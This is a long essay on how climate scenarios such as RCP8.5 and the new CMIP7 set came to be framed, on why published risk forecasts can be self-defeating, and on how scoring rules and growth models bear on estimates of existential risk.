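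Those two meanings differ once governments adopt climate policies. *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (Pielke 2026) quotes a 2021 passage in which the climate scientist Chris Field and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, still defended the business-as-usual label as "100% accurate" for a fossil-fuelled pathway with no climate policies. The label is a fair description of the scenario's assumptions, though it fits dozens of milder baselines equally well. But it was wrong as a description of where the world was heading in 2021, because many countries had climate policies by then.

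In *Emissions*, a commentary in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked researchers to stop presenting the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. They argued that it became less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. In a 2017 paper, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi had already questioned the scenario's coal assumption, doubting that the world had enough recoverable coal to burn. In 2019 Ritchie and Hausfather put business as usual at about 3°C of warming, well below the 4 or 5°C people associated with the phrase.

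*RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy, 2020) is the main published defence of RCP8.5. It compared the four pathways by total emissions since 2005, which matter more for warming than the emissions of any one year. RCP8.5 matched the real total to within 1%, and Schwalm and colleagues judged it the best of the four for assessing risk up to mid-century. TABLE Debates notes in its summary of the paper that by 2050 the totals expected under current and announced policies fall midway between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5. Schwalm and colleagues favoured RCP8.5 on the grounds that warming itself releases more greenhouse gas.

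Cumulative emissions are slow to reflect a change in annual emissions. Suppose emissions in a scenario grow by 2% a year, and real emissions do the same for fifteen years and then stop growing. Five years later, annual emissions are 9% below the scenario, but the total since the start is less than 2% below it. Something similar happened with RCP8.5. According to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, emissions roughly followed it until the early 2010s, then flattened, and have been closer to RCP4.5 over the past decade. The close match in 2020 is therefore weak evidence about 2100, the date that concerned Hausfather and Peters. An engineer planning a sea wall for 2040 could use RCP8.5 without much harm, but someone estimating risk at the end of the century could not treat it as the expected course.

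Other defenders argued that scientists need an extreme scenario to study dangers that appear only at high levels of warming. That is a good reason to run the simulation, whatever it is called. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought the change "not very substantive". The change does matter for estimating risk, because readers use the label to decide whether to treat the figure as a prediction.

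Calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" also made it easy to attack. In May 2026 President Trump said that the UN's top climate committee, the IPCC, had admitted the scenario was wrong. McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC had said no such thing and doesn't make the scenarios. But people who had heard for years that RCP8.5 was business as usual could easily mistake its replacement for evidence that a forecast had failed.

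### The newest scenarios

Trump was responding to the publication of the scenarios that climate modellers will use for the next IPCC report. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. They also dropped the no-policy baselines. According to Schmidt, this is because governments have already acted, so a future without climate policy is no longer business as usual.

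The seven new scenarios differ mainly in how efforts to cut emissions change over time. The warming figures below come from *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026), which ran all seven through a simple climate model.

| Scenario | Course of effort | Warming in 2100, median (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back existing policies | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | Same as High until mid-century, then deep cuts | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
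| Medium | Policies of 2025 continue, with nothing added | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Same as Medium until 2040, then stronger action | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Rapid strengthening | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | Strong action, with very large carbon removal later | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | The fastest cuts that seem plausible | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

In two of these scenarios, climate policy tightens late, which Van Vuuren and colleagues suggest could happen because people see the damage. In High-to-Low, about 25 years of neglect are followed by 50 years of deep emissions cuts, and the world in 2100 is about as warm as it would be after 75 years of today's modest policies.

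Van Vuuren and colleagues say that High is not business as usual and that Medium is not the most likely outcome. Medium is closest to the "policies already adopted" meaning of business as usual, except that its designers keep policies in force after their announced end dates. They count a government's promise only if actual policy backs it.

The highest scenarios in the previous three generations all reached 4.6–4.9°C in 2100, so 3.3°C is a large drop. Extreme warming is still possible, because the climate may respond more strongly than the median estimate. The World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* says warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. Under the Medium scenario, Hausfather finds a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150.

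The bottom of the range has moved up as well. Some older scenarios had emissions falling steeply from 2020, which did not happen, and the designers no longer consider it plausible to keep warming below 1.5°C throughout. Actual efforts to limit emissions fell between those in the most pessimistic and most optimistic scenarios.

Van Vuuren and colleagues told modellers to leave the effects of climate change on farming, energy use and economic growth out of all seven scenarios, because other researchers use the results to estimate those effects and would otherwise count them twice. The economy in the High scenario therefore grows as if more than 3°C of warming did it no harm. The designers acknowledge that this omission matters most for the hottest scenarios.

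### Current policies and pledges

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes separate warming estimates each year for current policies and for governments' pledges. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the October 2026 estimates are that warming would reach 2.8°C by 2100 if current policies continue, 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their pledges and make similar efforts afterwards, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. The world has already warmed by roughly 1.4°C.

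The 2026 pledge figure is higher than the 2.3–2.5°C in UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). The current-policy figure was 2.8°C in both years, down from 3.1°C in 2024. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* attributes the worse outlook to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions. UNEP replaced the American pledge in its calculation with a projection of current American policies. Removing the abandoned pledge also narrowed the gap between pledged and expected emissions, even though governments had made little progress in keeping their promises.

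Emissions are growing more slowly. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) gives average growth of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8% since 2016. Total emissions in 2025 were close to those of 2024, and the data are too uncertain to show whether emissions have peaked.

### Lower risk or better evidence

Ord calls a fall in estimated risk causal if people reduced the danger, and evidential if they learned that it was smaller than they thought. His evidential example is the narrower range for climate sensitivity, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The old range had not changed for forty years, but the IPCC gave it only a two-thirds chance of containing the true value. That left about a 1 in 6 chance that sensitivity was above 4.5°C, and Ord thought much of the existential risk from climate change came from that possibility. The IPCC is now 95% confident that sensitivity is below 5°C. This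 lowers the estimated risk because scientists know more about the climate, so the reduction should not be attributed to mitigation.

Evidence can also raise an estimate. Hausfather and colleagues note that the IPCC now expects more harm from a given amount of warming than it did before.

Ord counts the fall in expected emissions as causal, but the drop from RCP8.5 to the present course is a mixture of both kinds, because RCP8.5 was never the likely course without action. Hausfather and colleagues separate the two parts by putting a typical no-policy baseline in between:

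RCP8.5 − current policies = (RCP8.5 − typical baseline) + (typical baseline − current policies)

The extreme baseline is about 1.7°C warmer than a preliminary version of the Medium scenario, which gave 2.8°C of warming. The no-policy baselines in the IPCC's database average about 3.5°C, so progress on policy and technology accounts for about 0.7°C of the gap. The other 1.0°C is the difference between an extreme baseline and a typical one. Crediting climate action with the full 1.7°C would overstate its effect by a factor of about two and a half.

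The 0.7°C estimate depends on what emissions would have been without policy, which nobody can observe. Action achieved almost nothing relative to the lowest baselines and the full 1.7°C relative to RCP8.5. A middle baseline is the most reasonable guess, and two outside estimates support it. Before the Paris Agreement of 2015, the International Energy Agency projected 3.5°C of warming and the research group Climate Action Tracker projected 3.6°C. Climate Action Tracker's figure for current policies has since fallen by 1°C, to 2.6°C. Hausfather and colleagues add that many baselines in the database date from after 2011 and already include some of the fall in clean-energy costs, which would make 0.7°C slightly too low.

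People close to the scenarios describe the change differently. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped design both the old and new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 had "never been a likely outcome". Chris Smith, a co-author of the new scenarios, told them that RCP8.5 was plausible in 2010 and that people have since made it implausible. These statements are compatible, since action can remove a future that was already unlikely. Roger Pielke, a longtime critic of RCP8.5, disagrees with Smith and denies that cheap renewables or climate policy made the high end implausible. Even if he is right about RCP8.5, the more ordinary baselines near 3.5°C still leave a gap for policy and technology to explain.

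It is much harder to divide the 0.7°C between policy and technology that would have become cheap anyway. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a repost of UNEP's summary, reports that solar and wind power have outpaced the most optimistic forecasts and that climate policies have measurably cut emissions. Hausfather and colleagues think projections would have fallen somewhat even without the Paris Agreement, because clean energy was already getting cheaper.

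But governments had paid for much of that earlier progress. Bell Labs did early research on solar cells in the 1950s, and the US government funded more in the 1970s. German and Japanese subsidies then created a market large enough to bring prices down, and China later invested heavily in manufacturing. Most of this spending was due to government policy, though some of it predates any serious concern about the climate.

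The two causes also reinforce each other, so their separate contributions need not add up to the total, and no published estimate settles the actual split. Suppose policy alone would have cut warming by 0.2°C and cheaper technology alone by 0.3°C, but together they cut it by 0.7°C. Policy's contribution is 0.2°C if we count it first and 0.4°C if we add it to a world that already has the technology. Both figures are correct, because the extra 0.2°C comes only from combining the two.

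The High scenario gives a rough idea of how much of the progress would remain after a political reversal. It assumes the highest emissions its designers thought plausible, with policies rolled back and clean technology stalling, and still reaches only 3.3°C. That is slightly cooler than the average no-policy baseline of a decade ago. Hausfather attributes this partly to cheap solar, wind and batteries, which a change of government would not make expensive again.

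### What other risk estimates can borrow

Climate researchers give a separate figure for each assumption about effort:

| Assumption about effort | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|
| No climate policy (average of older baselines) | about 3.5°C |
| Current policies | 2.8°C |
| Current pledges in full | 2.6°C |
| Pledges and net-zero targets in full | about 2.1°C |

The differences between rows show how much each step lowers projected warming. Existing policy and technology have lowered it by about 0.7°C, carrying out the pledges would lower it by another 0.2°C, and meeting the net-zero targets by a further 0.5°C. Readers who distrust governments' promises can use the second row. The first row is out of date as a forecast, so the newest scenarios omit it, but it is still needed to judge what past effort achieved.

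An estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics could likewise give one figure for a world with no biosecurity measures, another for the laws and budgets now in force, and a third for a world in which governments kept every promise they had made. A forecaster could produce these figures now, but they would mean much less than the climate figures do.

Climate researchers can measure emissions every year and see which scenario the world is following, which is how they noticed that it had left RCP8.5. They can also convert a pledge into tonnes of emissions, and tonnes into degrees, using models tested against past warming. Nobody has a comparable unit for the danger of an engineered pandemic, and there is no agreed way to estimate how much a laboratory inspection or a new treaty would change the probability of catastrophe.

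Forecasters also cannot wait and see which figure was right. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe over a century at 3% and another puts it at 10%, each with a constant hazard rate. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 99.7% if the first is right and 99.0% if the second is. Someone who initially thought them equally credible would favour the first by 50.2% to 49.8% after such a decade.

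Some risks involve quantities that can be counted, such as nuclear warheads, which researchers have tracked for decades. Ord expects stockpiles, which have declined since 1986, to grow again. He thinks larger arsenals would increase the existential risk, but he knows of no established way for a war fought with today's arsenals to cause extinction, so a warhead count can't be converted into a probability of extinction. Similarly, climate models can project emissions from policies and warming from emissions, but they don't convert warming into a probability of existential catastrophe. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change therefore rests on his personal judgement.

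## When publishing an estimate changes the risk

People who read a risk estimate may act on it, and their actions can change the risk. A forecast that makes the outcome it predicts less likely is self-defeating. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, frames this effect in terms of probability, so a warning that cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 10% counts as self-defeating even if the catastrophe then happens.

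Ord's approach is awkward partly because some of the response he factors into his estimates may be a reaction to the estimates themselves.

### The fixed-point result

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority and reach would lead people to change their plans, which would change the outcome. Suppose an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a low price. Farmers who believe this plant less, and the price stays high. If the economist anticipates their reaction and predicts a high price instead, they plant more and the price falls, so each correction seems to need another.

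In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which can't influence anyone, from public ones, and asked whether a public prediction could still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. All three concluded that a correct public prediction is possible in principle.

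Their argument uses a response function, *R*, which gives the actual risk that results from each figure a forecaster could publish. If the forecaster publishes *p*, the risk becomes *R*(*p*). A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have reacted to it:

p = R(p)

At least one such figure must exist if *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the published figure never makes the actual risk jump. For a probability, the proof goes as follows:

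1. Let *g*(*p*) = *R*(*p*) − *p*, the amount by which the actual risk exceeds the published figure.
2. If the forecaster publishes 0, the gap is *R*(0), which can't be negative because it is a probability.
3. If the forecaster publishes 1, the gap is *R*(1) − 1, which can't be positive because no probability exceeds 1.
4. As *p* rises from 0 to 1, the gap moves without jumps from zero or more to zero or less, so it must equal zero somewhere. At that point *R*(*p*) = *p*.

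Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, illustrate this with a line drawn across a square. The horizontal axis is the published figure, the vertical axis is the actual risk, and the two are equal along the diagonal. Any line drawn from the left side to the right without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal. A more general theorem covers several forecasts published together, so in principle a whole table like Ord's could be self-consistent.

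If the risk always falls as the published forecast rises, the two match at only one figure. If higher forecasts raise the risk, they may match at several. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give the example of a newspaper that forecasts a bank run. Readers who expect a run withdraw their money, and with the response function in the example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct once published. Warnings about a weapon could work in the same way if they started an arms race, as the 1939 warning about a German atomic bomb helped to do.

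### Searching for a consistent figure

The proof does not show how to find the figure. One obvious method is for a forecaster to publish an estimate, see how people react, and then publish the new risk. Whether this works depends on how strongly they react.

Suppose the risk is 1/3 if people believe there is no danger, and each percentage point in the published forecast removes one percentage point of risk until none is left. Publishing a forecast *p* of up to 1/3 then makes the risk *R*(*p*) = 1/3 − *p*. The consistent forecast is 1/6, because publishing it lowers the risk to 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6. But if a forecaster starts by publishing 1/3, people respond with enough effort to remove the risk. The forecaster then publishes 0, people stop worrying, and the risk returns to 1/3.

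If people react half as strongly, *R*(*p*) = 1/3 − *p*/2 and the consistent estimate is 2/9, or about 22%. This time, repeatedly updating and publishing the estimate does make it converge on that value.

| Publication | Figure if *R*(*p*) = 1/3 − *p* | Figure if *R*(*p*) = 1/3 − *p*/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2nd | 0% | 16.7% |
| 3rd | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| 4th | 0% | 20.8% |
| 5th | 33.3% | 22.9% |
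| 6th | 0% | 21.9% |

In the right-hand column, each figure is on the opposite side of 2/9 from the one before and half as far away. Updating is sure to converge if the risk always changes by less than some fixed fraction, below one, of the change in the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a more general version of this condition for prediction models that engineers retrain on the results of the models' predictions. A consistent figure can exist even when updating doesn't converge. In the left-hand column, 1/6 is such a figure, and a forecaster who could work it out in advance could publish it.

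The example exaggerates the swings because people in it respond only to the latest figure. In reality, a vaccine factory built after one warning would probably still be there when the next estimate came out.

Working out the figure in advance requires knowing *R*. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, so there may be a correct figure that no forecaster ever discovers. Suppose *R*(*p*) = 1/3 − *bp*, where *b* is 1 if everyone believes the forecast and 0 if nobody does. The consistent figure is then 1/(3(1 + *b*)), which is 17% with full belief, 22% with half and 27% with a quarter. A forecaster who expects full belief but gets half will publish 17% when the actual risk is 25%. Pollsters can learn how voters react by comparing many polls with results, but nobody can do that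 with existential catastrophes.

For most existential risk estimates, this problem is probably small. Ord expected people to respond mainly to near misses and to the obvious power of new technologies, and one book can account for only a little of that response. If *R*(*p*) = 17% − 0.02*p*, a forecaster who ignored the effect of publication would say 17%, but the consistent figure is 16.7%. That difference is trivial given Ord's warning that each of his estimates could be three times too high or too low. The effect of publication would matter much more for an official body whose forecasts could trigger new laws.

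### Responses with a threshold

Suppose a government takes full action if the published forecast is 10% or more, which reduces the risk to 2%, and otherwise does nothing, which leaves the risk at 20%. A forecast of 20% is then wrong because the government acts on it and the risk falls to 2%. A forecast of 2% is also wrong, because the government does nothing and the risk stays at 20%. A forecast of 10% is five times too high, and one of 9.9% is about half the true risk. No forecast can match the resulting risk, because any forecast below 10% is too low and any other is too high.

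Real responses can have such jumps. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed level. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, collects other objections to the assumption of continuity. Shoppers react quite differently to a price of $40 than to one of $39.99, and voters see rounded poll results. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can only be a multiple of 10%.

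The objection about voters does not apply to a probability, which can take any value between 0 and 1 even though the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Rounding is still a problem, because forecasters like round numbers. In the first invented example, a forecaster limited to multiples of 10% could not publish 1/6. Publishing the nearest option, 20%, would lead to an actual risk of about 13%, which is a much smaller error than the threshold produces.

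Thresholds also cause less trouble when the forecaster doesn't know exactly where they are. If the government's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 5% and 15%, the chance of action rises gradually as the forecast rises through that range. The consistent forecast is then about 10.4%, because it has a 54% chance of triggering action, which leaves a 2% risk, and a 46% chance of not triggering it, which leaves a 20% risk. Someone who knew the threshold would forecast either 2% or 20% instead, but 10.4% is a best guess for someone who doesn't.

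Perdomo proves that a forecaster who chooses at random which estimate to publish can be right on average, even when the response has jumps. In the threshold example, the forecaster could publish 9.9% with probability 4/9 and 10% with probability 5/9. The average risk would then be 10%, almost the same as the average forecast. This might be acceptable for thousands of routine predictions, but for a single catastrophe it would mean deciding at random whether the government acts.

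Harel also argues that some reactions are too creative for anyone to foresee. For example, an astronomer might correctly calculate that no existing technology can stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth in 100 days, and an engineer who hears the news might then invent one that can. A flat prediction that the asteroid will hit would be wrong. A probability estimate is less vulnerable to this problem, because the astronomer can allow for a small chance that somebody finds a solution without knowing what it would be.

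Nobody can publish a correct forecast about people who are determined to prove it wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player must show their coin first. They thought such cases unimportant in practice, but Harel suggests that firms may create shortages to discredit the economists who set price controls. Few people would risk extinction to discredit a forecaster, so such cases are probably rare for existential risk estimates.

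### Consistent forecasts and scoring rules

Performative prediction is the field of machine learning that studies predictions which influence what they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to make such predictions accurate. One is learning the pattern in the world as it is. The other is steering, or using the prediction to push the world towards an outcome that is easier to predict.

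A self-consistent forecast can be useless. In Perdomo's example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and a figure just above it will be right on average, but the forecasts will explain none of the variation in outcomes. Forecasts of 0% or 100% would be off by one percentage point but much more informative, because the event would almost never or almost always occur. The average squared error would fall from 0.25 to 0.01.

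In Perdomo's example, forecasts of 0% and 100% are equally accurate, but if the event is a catastrophe, only the 0% forecast leaves people safe. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to choose between forecasts that influence the outcome.

It is also hard to reward accuracy. Forecasting tournaments often use a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score if they report what they believe. A common one sets a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. With an actual risk *r*, the expected penalty is

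r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p²

If *r* is fixed, the expected penalty under the scoring rule is lowest when *p* = *r*. But if *r* depends on *p*, a forecast that differs from the actual risk can have a lower expected penalty. In the invented example with *R*(*p*) = 1/3 − *p*, the consistent forecast of 1/6 has an expected penalty of 0.139. Publishing 28% gives the lowest expected penalty, 0.102, even though it reduces the actual risk to 5.6%, a fifth of the published figure.

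A small move away from the consistent figure costs almost nothing in accuracy, but it can make the outcome noticeably more predictable. A commenter on the post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* gives the same explanation. At the consistent figure, the expected penalty changes at the rate

(change in actual risk per unit of forecast) × (1 − 2p)

When warnings reduce the risk, the first factor is negative. If the consistent figure is below 50%, raising the forecast lowers the penalty, so the forecaster gains by exaggerating the risk. If the consistent figure is above 50%, the forecaster gains by understating the risk, because a lower forecast keeps the catastrophe likely and therefore easier to predict.

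Oesterheld and colleagues show that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem for every response function, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never consistent. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds that the direction of the error depends on how people respond to the forecast. Forecasters gain by understating probabilities below 50% when the true probability moves towards the forecast, and by overstating them when extreme forecasts push the true probability back towards 50%.

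The proposed remedies have drawbacks. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can design scoring rules that make the error as small as they like if they know a limit on how strongly people respond to the forecast. But under such a rule, a human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. Chan suggests a fixed salary with a penalty for misreporting, which works only if an auditor can tell what the forecaster should have reported.

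These findings mostly concern forecasts that somebody can score, such as forecasts of smaller and more frequent disasters. Nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, but people who publish existential risk estimates have other reasons to skew them, such as wanting readers to act.

### Alarm and complacency

In the first invented example, a campaigner who cared only about safety would exaggerate even more than the scored forecaster, because publishing 1/3 removes the risk altogether. Schubert distinguishes warnings from predictions, and a warning stated as a prediction is more alarming. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a blog post that builds on Schubert's, suggests that this is why climate scientists often sound gloomier in the popular media than in their papers. On this account, they worry that a forecast that allowed for new climate policies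 would weaken the concern that produces those policies. This explanation is plausible, but the post has no data for it.

Some philosophers defend this use of prophecy. Jean-Pierre Dupuy (2020), in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, quotes Hans Jonas, who held that people prophesy doom to prevent it and that it would be deeply unjust to mock them afterwards because the worst had not happened. Dupuy sees disbelief as the main obstacle. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he argues that people can fail to see even obvious atrocities, and that a prophet of doom must find a way around this. According to the review *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, Dupuy wants people to regard catastrophes as inevitable and to predict them "so that they will not come true". Taken literally, this would mean publishing a probability of 100% for a disaster the forecaster hopes to avert,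 and readers who believed it might give up.

Reassuring forecasts can do harm too. In the threshold example, a forecaster might expect the government to act and publish a remaining risk of 2%. The government would then see no reason to act, and the risk would be 20%. Any all-things-considered estimate carries some of this danger, because readers may take a low figure as a reason to skip the effort that made it low. Chan describes a similar effect in elections, where supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win may stay at home.

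Complacency also depends on how people respond to each other. In Palacio-Vera's model, "trackers" do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits" do the opposite. Suppose forecasters publish a low estimate of pandemic risk because they expect most governments to fund better defences. A tracker government would fund them too, while a hermit would save its money and rely on the others. The optimistic forecast would therefore tend to be self-fulfilling among trackers but self-defeating among hermits. Real governments probably include both, so a forecaster would need to know the proportion of each to predict the forecast's effect.

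### When averted disasters look like false alarms

Exaggeration works only while people believe it, and even honest forecasters can lose trust when their warnings prevent the harm they predicted. Harel notes that a theory may start to make wrong predictions just when it becomes well known and credible, which damages its record.

Suppose people think a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or an alarmist, and both types issue warnings of a 30% risk. If the forecaster is reliable, the risk is 30% without action and 5% with it. If the forecaster is an alarmist, the risk is 1% whether or not people act. People act on five such warnings, and no disaster happens. They should then put the chance that the forecaster is reliable at 45%, because either type would probably have had this record. If they ignore the effect of their actions and expect a reliable forecaster's warnings to come true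 30% of the time, they will put it at only 15%.

Lost trust makes the next warning less effective. In the earlier example, the consistent risk rose from 17% to 27% when belief fell from full to a quarter. A forecaster who exaggerates may therefore reduce one risk but make later warnings, including other people's, easier to ignore.

Harel proposes a way to tell a self-defeating forecast from a plain mistake. A forecast is self-defeating if the theory behind it predicted well before people believed it and began to fail because they acted on it. Harel's example is the snow leopard, which many scientists once expected to go extinct soon. Conservationists responded, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature stopped classing it as endangered. The example offers some support, though better counts of the animals could also lead to a new classification. The test can't be applied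 to human extinction, since no theory can have a record of predicting it correctly.

### What conditional forecasts solve

Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by stating the risk separately for each level of effort. In the threshold example, they could publish "20% if the government does nothing and 2% if it takes full action". Both figures remain correct whatever the government decides. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends this approach because it lets experts issue a warning and an accurate prediction together.

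In the averaging formula, publication mainly changes the probability of each path rather than the risk along it. In the earlier example, the risk is 30% if effort stays flat and 10% if it grows. Publishing those figures might raise the chance of growth from 75% to 90%. The overall risk would then fall from 15% to 12%, but the 30% and 10% estimates would still be correct.

Anyone who needs a single figure, for example to compare pandemics with nuclear war, still has to estimate how likely each path is after publication. If the condition that defines a path is vague, publication may also change the risk within that path. For example, "biosecurity spending doubles" covers both careful investment and a panicked rush, and a detailed forecast might show attackers where the defences are weakest.

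People also drop the conditions when they repeat an estimate, as happened with RCP8.5 and with Rohin Shah's estimate for AI. When readers keep the conditions in mind, honest forecasters are less exposed to unfair blame, because a warning that assumed effort would stay flat was not a false alarm if effort grew. But alarmists also escape blame this way, since nobody can check a forecast whose condition was never met.

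This can give forecasters a reason to mislead. Suppose the risk is 5% with a treaty and 8% without one, and the government thinks a reduction of three percentage points is too small to justify signing. Under the squared-error rule, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is 0.048 if the government signs and 0.074 if it doesn't. A forecaster can get the lower penalty by claiming that the risk without a treaty is 30%. The government then signs, and the false forecast is never scored. Oesterheld and colleagues cite a proposal that decision makers should sometimes choose at random, so that every conditional forecast has some chance of being tested, but a government is unlikely to decide on a treaty this way.

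## Predicting how much effort society will make

A forecaster who knows the risk along every effort path still has to judge how likely society is to follow each one. When society makes the effort matters as well as how much it makes, because a safeguard built in 2030 protects people sixty years longer than one built in 2090.

### Why the timing of effort matters

To turn yearly hazard rates into a risk over a century, add up the rates and apply

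P(catastrophe) = 1 − e^(−sum of yearly hazard rates)

The probability is lower than the sum because a catastrophe can happen only once. The rates in this table are invented, though the first two totals match Ord's 1 in 3 and 1 in 6.

| Hazard rate (illustration) | Sum over 100 years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% a year throughout | 0.40 | 33% |
| 0.4% at first, falling by 1.85% a year from the start | 0.18 | 17%, or about 1 in 6 |
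| 0.4% for 30 years, then falling by 1.85% a year | 0.28 | 24% |

A fall of 1.85% a year means each year's rate is 1.85% lower than the last, so the rate halves about every 37 years and ends the century at 0.06%. This steady, modest improvement is enough to halve the total. If the improvement starts 30 years late, society loses nearly half of the benefit, even though the rate then falls just as fast.

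Today's yearly rate may be far lower than 0.4% even if Ord's 1 in 6 is right, because most of his risk comes from technologies he expects later in the century. His estimate also doesn't imply that the rate has started to fall. The economist Philip Trammell made a similar point in a comment on leopold's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a forum post presenting a draft paper by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner. For the sake of argument, Trammell supposed a current rate of 1% per century, or 0.01% a year. A rate that began there would have to grow by about 4.4% a year, reaching 0.8% by the end of the century, to produce a total of 1 in 6.

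The rising and falling paths have the same total risk but leave very different amounts of time to respond. On the falling path, half of the risk comes in the first 30 years. On the rising path, about three-quarters comes in the last 30, so effort that took decades to build up could still prevent most of it.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Some economists try to predict future effort from people's preferences instead of extending a trend in spending. Charles Jones argued in 2016 that as people get richer, another holiday or a bigger car adds less to their welfare, while staying alive to enjoy what they have becomes worth more. They should therefore spend a growing share of their income on safety.

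Rich countries seem to have moved in this direction. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, lists several signs: health's share of both research and total spending has risen, the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has increased steeply since 1970, and research on alternative energy has grown.

Jones was mainly modelling the risk that individuals die. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, extended the idea to risks that threaten everyone, in a model that other researchers usually cite by its 2020 version. Its hazard function, the rule that gives the hazard rate, is

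hazard rate = *k* × *C*^ε ÷ *H*^β

Here *C* is the world's total consumption, *H* is its total safety spending, and *k* is a constant. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the danger, and β measures how strongly safety spending lowers it. Aschenbrenner uses totals because the danger from nuclear winter, for example, depends on the total number of weapons, not the number per person.

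Before working out what people would choose, Aschenbrenner considers a society that keeps a fixed share of its workers and scientists on safety. This resembles business as usual, with safety keeping today's share of a growing economy. Consumption and safety then grow together, and the outcome depends on the difference between the exponents ε and β. If both consumption and safety grow sevenfold over a century, the hazard rate rises by a factor of 2.6 when ε exceeds β by 0.5, and falls by the same factor when β exceeds ε by 0.5. A forecaster who assumes a constant safety share therefore needs to know which exponent is larger to tell whether the risk will rise or fall, and nobody has measured either for existential risk.

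### The planner's choice

Trammell and Aschenbrenner later built a simpler model, partly in answer to the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people had asserted the hope of falling risk without much defence. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), *A* is the most that society could consume with its technology, and *x* is the fraction that it does consume. Actual consumption is *C* = *Ax*. Society gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky production or by paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard function is

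hazard rate = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β

with β greater than α, and α greater than zero. If α = 1 and β = 2, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate when *x* stays the same. But a society that kept consumption flat while its technology doubled would halve *x*. The rate would then be 2 × ¼, or half of what it was. The condition that β exceeds α ensures that society can always buy a lower risk this way. Without it, people could escape catastrophe only by letting consumption shrink towards nothing.

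An imaginary planner chooses *x* at every date to maximise expected welfare, giving less weight to later years. Welfare at any moment is

*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−γ) − 1) ÷ (1 − γ)

The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ = 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare approaches a ceiling.

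Raising consumption by 1% makes people slightly better off, but it also raises the hazard rate by about β%. The planner stops when the gain equals the expected loss:

*C*^(1−γ) = β × hazard rate × *V*

*V* is the value the planner puts on everything still to come. When γ is above 1, *V* eventually levels off. If γ is 1.5, the planner then halves the hazard rate every time consumption quadruples. An impatient planner does the same, but later, so this behavior doesn't require any special concern for distant generations.

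While people are poor, the left side of the equation is larger even if society spends nothing on safety. The planner accepts each new technology, and the hazard rate rises. Once people are rich enough, the two sides become equal and the planner starts to give up consumption for safety, so the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution in developing economies.

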